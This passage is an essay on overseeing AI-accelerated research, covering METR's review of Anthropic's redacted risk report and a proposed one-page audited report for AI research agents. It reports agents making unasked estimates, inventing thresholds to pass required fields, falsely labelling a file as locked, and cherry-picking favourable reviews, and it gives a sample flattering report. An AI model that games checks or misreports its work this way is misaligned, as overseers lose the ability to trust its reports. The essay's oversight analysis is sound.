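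Anthropic's reason is plausible, because an account of exactly what speeds up research would help a competitor. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. In this case, the redactions did not stop METR from publishing a higher, less reassuring estimate than Anthropic's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the full evidence is stronger than the public evidence. However, METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

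A marked redaction is better than a silent omission. In Dye's model, a reporter can hide bad news because the reader doesn't know whether any evidence exists, and METR's list of missing material removes that doubt. Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, was harder to judge because it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including a staff survey. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found no specific redactions to comment on and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

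METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for similar details about an Anthropic productivity survey, such as the exact question and how long people spent answering. Neither detail seems likely to help a competitor train a better model, so commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold them.

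The number of redactions is also a poor measure of openness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had much less to reveal than the team that spent eleven weeks with the company's data.

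### Who should see the full evidence

An evaluator that depends on a company's permission can lose access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It did this partway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. METR took no payment, but financial independence doesn't give an evaluator the power to demand information.

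Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena the unredacted report. A less confrontational arrangement would let a regulator read it and publish a short statement on whether the redactions hide anything that would change the conclusion. The company would keep its secrets from competitors, and the public would have a second opinion on what was missing.

California's law includes part of this arrangement. A company may redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, for example, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years. An investigator could later check whether the stated reason was genuine, if the company had saved the right records.

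### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic next updated its position in documents for investors. Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus, which it filed as it prepared to sell shares to the public:

- On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.
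- On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold. That statement is compatible with the filing, because it concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's expected progress. But a regulator who read only the document about the model could easily have missed the change. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

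It makes sense to let expectations count, because by the time benchmark scores show that research has sped up, the company has already done the research. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not name the future models or state how much acceleration it expected and when. It could give its forecasts to a regulator in a dated, sealed file and publish them once they were no longer commercially sensitive, so that readers would eventually learn whether its expectations had been reasonable.

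### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026. In September 2026, it announced that it had succeeded. The company had also decided what counted as success and measured its own progress.

"Intern" is a difficult standard to check, because human interns vary and no outside body defines what an automated one must do. OpenAI published useful evidence about its agents, including how often they completed tasks. But people had stepped in on more than half of the longer tasks that succeeded, and readers might disagree about whether that is normal for an intern or disqualifying.

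Outsiders can't read the session records behind OpenAI's success rates. The company also changed its method between its September and November reports, which may well have improved the measure but makes progress harder to judge. OpenAI could ask an outsider to recalculate one month's results with both methods.

The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It still has time to publish a set of tasks, a pass mark and a limit on human help, and to ask an outside group to grade the results. The public could then see if the company missed its goal, which would make a success more convincing.

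### What an outsider could check

Readers of these disclosures could check the wording of the claims more easily than the measurements behind them.

| Claim | What outsiders can examine | What they cannot examine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Scores of released models, and METR's estimates with their ranges | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
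| AI causes most of the current acceleration | METR's rough estimate of 80% and its reasons for doubt | Much of the evidence behind the estimate |
| Anthropic has met its threshold | The policy's definition and the company's filings | The forecasts behind the decision |
| OpenAI has built a research intern | OpenAI's published success rates | The session records and the classifier's individual verdicts |

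Even scores for released models can mislead, because they leave out models a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores for unreleased models made a lasting acceleration look more likely.

### What happens between reports

A company can find a serious fault just after issuing a report and not tell outsiders for months, or it may not find the fault at all. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. When it disclosed the gap in August, it also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological risks. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts the disclosure of such mistakes in the company's favour,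 assuming it is not "silently omitting the worst of it".

When research speeds up, more progress happens between reports made at fixed intervals. If the pace has doubled, six months contains as much progress as a year used to, and a yearly audit in Illinois would cover what used to be two years of progress. A regulator would have to halve the interval to keep the amount of progress between reports constant.

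More frequent 186-page reports would be hard to read, so a regulator could instead ask for a short notice when something important changes. Public release is a poor trigger for that notice, because a model can speed up research for months without ever being released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not plan to release an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than its best public one.

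A better trigger would be the day a model becomes available to most of a company's employees, a date that METR used in its assessment. The company could also be required to notify the regulator whenever its estimate of acceleration comes within, say, 10% of its threshold. With a threshold of 2, an estimate of 1.97 would have required a notice in the summer, and the regulator could have asked about it before the August report came out.

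## A report for a reviewer who has one hour a quarter

Unlike most regulators, a research director can decide what a report must contain, who writes each part and who checks it. The design below is for a director who has one hour a quarter to review a project. The director reads a single page, and each entry on it links to a fuller report and to the log.

The closest model is the report to a clinical trial's data monitoring committee. *DMC reports in the 21st century* (Vandemeulebroecke, Baillie and colleagues, 2023) discusses these reports. The director faces much the same choice as these committees, which can also recommend changing a trial, according to the guideline *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.

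### The ten items

Nobody has tested this report as a whole. In the last column, "experiment" means researchers have tested something similar on AI agents or on people checking the agents' work. "Analogy" means the support comes from another field, such as medicine or auditing, and "argument" means it comes from reasoning alone.

| Item | Reason to include it | Who writes it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
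| 1. Decisions needed now | The director should know what the hour is for | The researcher in charge | Analogy |
| 2. Goals and measures as first recorded, with dated changes | The agents could otherwise choose a goal that fits the results | Software copies the plan, and the agent explains each change | Experiment |
| 3. Attempt count and what became of every run | The best of many results looks better than it is | Software, from the log | Experiment for correcting for the count, analogy for tracking every run |
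| 4. Main results, with uncertainty and provenance | A number may be noise or may belong to another run | Software inserts the numbers, and the agent explains them | Experiment for provenance, argument for uncertainty |
| 5. Failed and abandoned work | Someone may otherwise pay to repeat it | Software lists it, and the agent gives reasons | Analogy |
| 6. Choices the agent made unasked | A small choice can change the result | A separate monitoring model finds them, and the agent comments | Experiment, with mixed results |
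| 7. Incidents and resources used | A standing entry makes silence noticeable | Software, from logs and bills | Analogy |
| 8. Last quarter's forecasts against outcomes | The director learns how far to trust the next forecast | Software copies the forecasts and adds the outcomes | Argument |
| 9. What remains unverified | Readers may assume that someone checked everything | The auditor, using the agents' fault reports | Argument |
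| 10. The auditor's note | The reporter can't check itself independently | An auditor chosen by the director | Analogy |

The agent mostly writes explanations, while software supplies the numbers. The agent may reply to the auditor's note but can't edit it or choose which claims the auditor samples. It reports its own faults after each task, but the auditor decides which of them go on the page and adds any others.

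Fixing the plan in advance and counting every attempt have the best experimental support. In *CONFIRM*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system for brain-imaging research in which a language model writes the analysis plan and software locks it before anyone sees a result. The software then applies fixed tests, such as whether the result survives a correction for the number of analyses tried. It sets that number to the largest of three counts (the tests the agent declared, those in its history and those the software observed), so an agent gains nothing by declaring one test and running 20.

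Wei and colleagues tried the system on 150 claims with deliberate flaws. It accepted at most 3% of them, while the comparison systems accepted 23% to 38%. But most of the flaws corresponded directly to one of the fixed tests, so the system was already set up to check for them. It also accepted at most 61% of the claims that published research supports.

Keeping a record of failed runs also matters. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026), which describes a benchmark for research agents, points out that a system can seem to improve simply because its difficult runs crash and aren't counted. The benchmark's designers therefore keep records of every attempted trial, including failures.

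Choices that an agent makes without asking are easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people supervised an agent while it worked out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. A report entry such as "I estimated the child's price" would have disclosed the choice and taken a few seconds to read.

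The auditor's note should be separate because agents can be selective about criticism. In two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), both agents received several AI reviews of their papers. Both gave too much weight to the one lenient review and cited it in their final reports, although the other reviews were far less favourable.

The forecasts become more useful as they accumulate. Suppose the agents make ten independent forecasts, each with a stated 80% chance of success. If those estimates are accurate, there is about a 3% chance that five or fewer will succeed. A director who sees five or fewer successes should discount the next 80% forecast.

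### One project, two reports

The hypothetical project has now reached week 12. This is how a reporter who wants a second phase might describe it:

> Phase one is complete. After 400 experiments, our agents have identified a clear front-runner, method 7, with gains of up to 3.4 points on an improved version of the test. A follow-up test also showed a gain. Method 7 appears to work by handling long documents better, which opens up exciting directions for phase two. The agents quickly resolved a minor technical issue and learned valuable lessons from the other methods. An independent auditor confirmed more than 90% of the claims it checked. We recommend approving phase two now so the team can keep its momentum.

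Every number in this version is correct. The one-page report below covers the same project. Its last column, which the director would not see, shows how the flattering version differs.

| Item | Entry in the report | What the flattering version did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision needed by Friday | End the project, spend $8,000 to test method 7 on four times as many questions, or spend $144,000 on phase two. The researcher recommends the larger test. | Offered only phase two |
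| 2. Goal and changes | Week 0: gain at least 2 points on a fresh test. Week 5: the agents replaced the main test because 12% of its answer keys were wrong. Method 7 had ranked fourth of six on the old test. | Left out the goal and the old ranking, and called the new test "improved" |
| 3. Attempts | 20 methods and 400 runs: 290 counted, 30 crashed, 50 stopped early and 30 excluded for a wrong setting. | Used "400 experiments" to make the evidence for one method sound larger |
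| 4. Main result | Method 7 gained 0.9 points on the fresh test (95% interval −1.1 to 2.9, run 398), which is below the goal. It had gained 2.3 points on the main test, as the best of 20 methods. | Gave the best single run, and reduced the fresh test to "also showed a gain" |
| 5. Failed and abandoned work | The other 19 methods gained between −1.8 and 1.9 points on the main test. Many could still have a small benefit. In week 10, the agents dropped a plan to combine methods 7 and 12. | Replaced the results with "valuable lessons" |
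| 6. Choices made unasked | The agents left out 30 fresh-test questions that timed out. Counting them as wrong would lower the gain to 0.5 points. | Left this out |
| 7. Incidents and resources | One fault in the scoring code, found in week 3. Software rescored all 40 affected runs. Last independent check: week 10. Cost: $151,000, against a budget of $144,000. | Called the fault "minor" and left out the overspending |
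| 8. Forecasts | In week 0, the agents gave an 80% chance of reaching the goal. They did not reach it. They now give a 15% chance that the larger test will show a gain of at least 2 points. | Left out both forecasts |
| 9. Unverified | Why method 7 might help, whether it helps other models, and why the agents stopped nine of the 50 runs. | Offered a guess about long documents as the likely explanation |
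| 10. Auditor's note | "I checked the five claims that matter most to the decision and ten others at random. One of the ten gave a running time from the wrong method. The same mistake affected two more claims. I found no reason for nine of the early stops. My opinion is qualified." | Turned 14 correct claims out of 15 into "more than 90%", and left out the other problems |

The flattering version makes phase two look much more attractive than it is. Based on the fresh test alone, the chance that method 7's true gain is at least 2 points is about 14%. The larger test would halve the standard error to 0.5 points for about an eighteenth of phase two's cost.

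The honest version is also easier to act on. Its first entry includes a cheaper option that the flattering version leaves out, and its sixth shows the director what to ask about. It doesn't make the project look like a waste, because the team learned, before anyone spent another $144,000, that its favourite method probably falls short.

### How to use the hour

The hour is enough only if others have already done much of the checking. The reporter should submit the final report at least a week before the review, so the auditor can draw a sample once the text can no longer change. The director then receives the page and the auditor's note together.

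| Minutes | What the director does |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Reads the decision and the original goal, and writes down what result would justify each option |
| 5–15 | Reads the auditor's note, the unverified items and the choices made unasked |
| 15–25 | Reads the results, attempt count and other entries |
| 25–35 | Opens the records behind the two most important claims and one randomly chosen run |
| 35–45 | Questions the researcher in charge |
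| 45–50 | Talks to the auditor alone |
| 50–60 | Decides, and records the reasons and any questions, with a name and a date for each answer |

The order is deliberate, because a director who reads the agent's explanation first may let it influence how they judge everything else. In a second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

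The idea of a private talk with the auditor comes from clinical trials. In *Protocol for a cluster randomised controlled trial*, a study of follow-up care for people with new hearing aids, the monitoring committee has open and closed meetings. The trial's managers may observe the open meetings, but only the independent members and a statistician who has seen the unblinded data attend the closed ones. An auditor may similarly be more willing to criticise a project when its researcher isn't present.

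No one has tested this timetable, and some reviews will need a different one. If the auditor gives an adverse opinion, for example, the director should probably spend the whole hour on the reasons for it and postpone the decision.

### What can't wait for the next review

Some problems become much more expensive over 12 weeks. The director should hear within one working day if:

- a fault could change the main result or the director's last decision
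- anyone changes the goal or the main measure
- spending runs more than 10% ahead of the plan
- an agent uses data, accounts or computers it has no permission to use
- the log has a gap or disagrees with an independent record
- the auditor can't get access to something or asks for a review.

In the sample project, this rule would have produced two notices, one about the scoring fault in week 3 and one about the new test in week 5. The overspending was only about 5%, so it could wait.

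Software should send the notice whenever it can detect the event from the log. Researchers and auditors should also be able to send one directly. The researcher in charge may add an explanation but can't hold the notice back, because a notice that can be held back could get lost like any other bad news. As a similar safeguard, the hearing-aid trial's monitoring committee can call meetings between the planned ones.

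A notice alone may not stop the work. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the work continues, from a gate, which prevents the next step. The last three triggers on the list should work as gates, at least for the affected part of the project. If the director is on holiday, a named deputy should decide, and the software shouldn't treat silence as approval.

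If software checks all six conditions on each of 60 working days, and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the director would get three or four false alarms a quarter, which is probably tolerable. At 10%, there would be 36, and the director would soon stop reading the alerts.

### The records underneath

Most of the items depend on a log that the agents can't change unnoticed. Several new tools use hashing to protect such a log. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. With the common SHA-256 function, the code has 64 characters, and changing a single letter of the file produces a completely different code. Two files with the same code almost certainly have the same contents.

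In a hash chain, each log entry includes a code computed from the entry before it. If an agent later edits the entry for run 212, that entry's code no longer matches the one stored with run 213. Someone who controls the entire log could still edit the entry and recalculate every later code. If software sends the latest code to the auditor each day, a log rewritten this way would no longer match the auditor's copy.

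A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the entry was true when it was recorded. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with the software that runs a coding agent and records what it does. They made the software leave out the agent's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

As a remedy, they tested a second record, kept outside that software, of the messages to and from the language model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The second record also revealed an accidental fault in a widely used tool, which had left out some of the model's requested actions in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. The second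 record is the best-tested part of the record-keeping described here, but the tests used coding runs of at most seven minutes, and a 12-week project would be a harder test.

Even agents with no reason to mislead can get their own records wrong. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five research runs. In three of them, after software shortened the agent's conversation, the agent mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers therefore took all times from a separate management record. A director should likewise take dates and costs from a separate record.

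#### Notebooks

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that keeps two linked records. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and decisions. It can replace an entry but not erase it, so a reader can see that a conclusion changed. The application separately records every action it observes, along with the hashes of the files involved. If the agent cites a graph and later regenerates it, the application marks the citation as out of date.

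The agent has no tool for writing to this second record. But it can run commands with the user's permissions, and the record is an ordinary file in the project folder, so the agent could still change it. A company would be wise to keep a copy elsewhere. The record also leaves out software versions and random seeds, which someone may need to repeat a run. The developers' assistant scored higher than two commercial ones on 20 research tasks, but they note that this comparison assessed the delivered files and did not test the record.

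IdeaHorizon's *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter system for projects that last tens of hours. The system blocks experiments until the agent has locked a plan. The agent can amend the plan but must give a reason, and the system keeps the old version and computes the differences itself. It also counts completed commitments from its records instead of asking the agent. In an earlier project, an agent failed to lock a manuscript with the proper tool, so it saved the file again with a label saying it was locked. The current system rejects such labels. IdeaHorizon reports no benchmark, and its evidence comes from its own projects.

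#### Links from claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that lets a reader follow links from a claim back to the files, actions and checks behind it. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and reported that its tests passed. The links showed that the agent had added a safeguard only after the first successful test, and they identified the later test that covered it. Such links would help a director see what "all tests passed" means.

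Kim and colleagues illustrated the tool with two case studies but did not test whether it helps people find errors. The tool uses a language model to link related pieces of evidence, and those links can be wrong. It therefore keeps the original records available, and the director should open them for any claim that affects the decision.

#### Project management

An agent "skill" is a set of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) used skills to run a climate-data project across 74 agent sessions. The agents kept the project's tasks, decisions and reviews in plain text files, so the work didn't depend on any one agent's memory. When reviewers rejected an idea, the agents sent it back for more reading. When a forecasting method failed to meet the standard recorded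 for it beforehand, they reported the hypothesis as refuted.

Software later reproduced all 77 of the numerical claims it checked in the paper. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single project with no comparison group. A person had asked for the final check, and people intervened four times during the research. It is unclear how much of the result came from the skill.

#### Proposals

Other ideas are still only proposals. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies that use agents as participants. Researchers would use it to record the exact model and prompts and to disclose any pilot tests. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a public register of AI-generated hypotheses that would also preserve failed attempts. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*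 (2026) calls for records of an agent's actions that neither the agent nor its operator could later deny or alter.

A measurement can be unreliable even when its records are good. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes two studies in which software logged every request to a language model before and after sending it, and hashed the results. The records had no visible defects, but both measurements failed the reliability standard that the researchers had set in advance. An auditor should therefore repeat some of the main measurements as well as check the log.

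### Three objections

#### Fixed formats invite box-ticking

An agent will fill in a required field even when it has nothing useful to write. IdeaHorizon once required every hypothesis to include a numerical threshold for failure. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the agent made up thresholds, stating that a gap of 20 years would refute the hypothesis and a gap of 30 would weaken it. Another check required at least five citations. An agent could pass it by scattering citations through the text, while a short paper with three good ones failed.

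Fixed requirements should cover only facts that software can establish, such as the number of runs. Entries that need judgement should allow "none" or "not applicable", with a reason, and the auditor can examine a few of these answers each quarter. For example, if the agents report no choices made without asking in 400 runs, the auditor should look for some.

Ticks can mislead the reader too. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed people a list of a task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent claimed to have met. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect the ticks contributed. The director's page should therefore contain results and reasons instead of ticks.

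#### Full disclosure buries the reader

This objection is right about what the director should read. A project with 400 runs could easily produce thousands of pages. *Nomad* (2026), which describes an AI system that explores topics and writes reports, acknowledges that such reports are often overwhelming, so the system puts a short summary first and checks the citations in each section.

The director doesn't have to read everything the agents disclose, because software and the auditor can check the rest. The one-page limit applies only to the summary. If an entry needs more space, the researcher should shorten another entry or move the detail to a linked page, but keep all ten items.

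A clearer page may save time without making the director a much better judge. The new display in the final study also listed the agent's assumptions and linked them to the evidence. People who correctly spotted an error took about 230 seconds with the display and 271 seconds without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with it and 73% without it, a difference that could easily be chance with only 12 participants. The tasks were also much smaller than a research project. The lack of a clear gain in accuracy is a good reason to spend some of the saved time on the auditor's findings and the records instead of simply shortening the review.

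#### Pre-commitment hampers discovery

Researchers often find something valuable while looking for something else, and a rigid plan could stop agents from pursuing it. The design therefore allows dated amendments to the plan at any time. Only a change to the goal or the main measure has to reach the director straight away.

Wei and colleagues' system combines exploration with a fixed standard. When a claim fails, it stays on the record as a failure, but the language model can propose new analyses of the same question. Each one adds to the attempt count, so later analyses need stronger evidence. A new analysis that succeeds counts as exploratory until it also passes on data that the agents did not use in the search.

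In the sample project, the agents could have tried any number of new methods before the fresh test. The report would label an unexpected discovery as exploratory and list the cost of a proper test among the decisions.

Strict standards can also reject well-supported claims. The system in *CONFIRM* missed at least 39% of the claims that published research supports, so a director who ended every line of work that failed such a test would lose some good ideas. The report should present a result as established only if it meets the standard, but the director can still fund more work on a promising idea, knowing that it failed the test.
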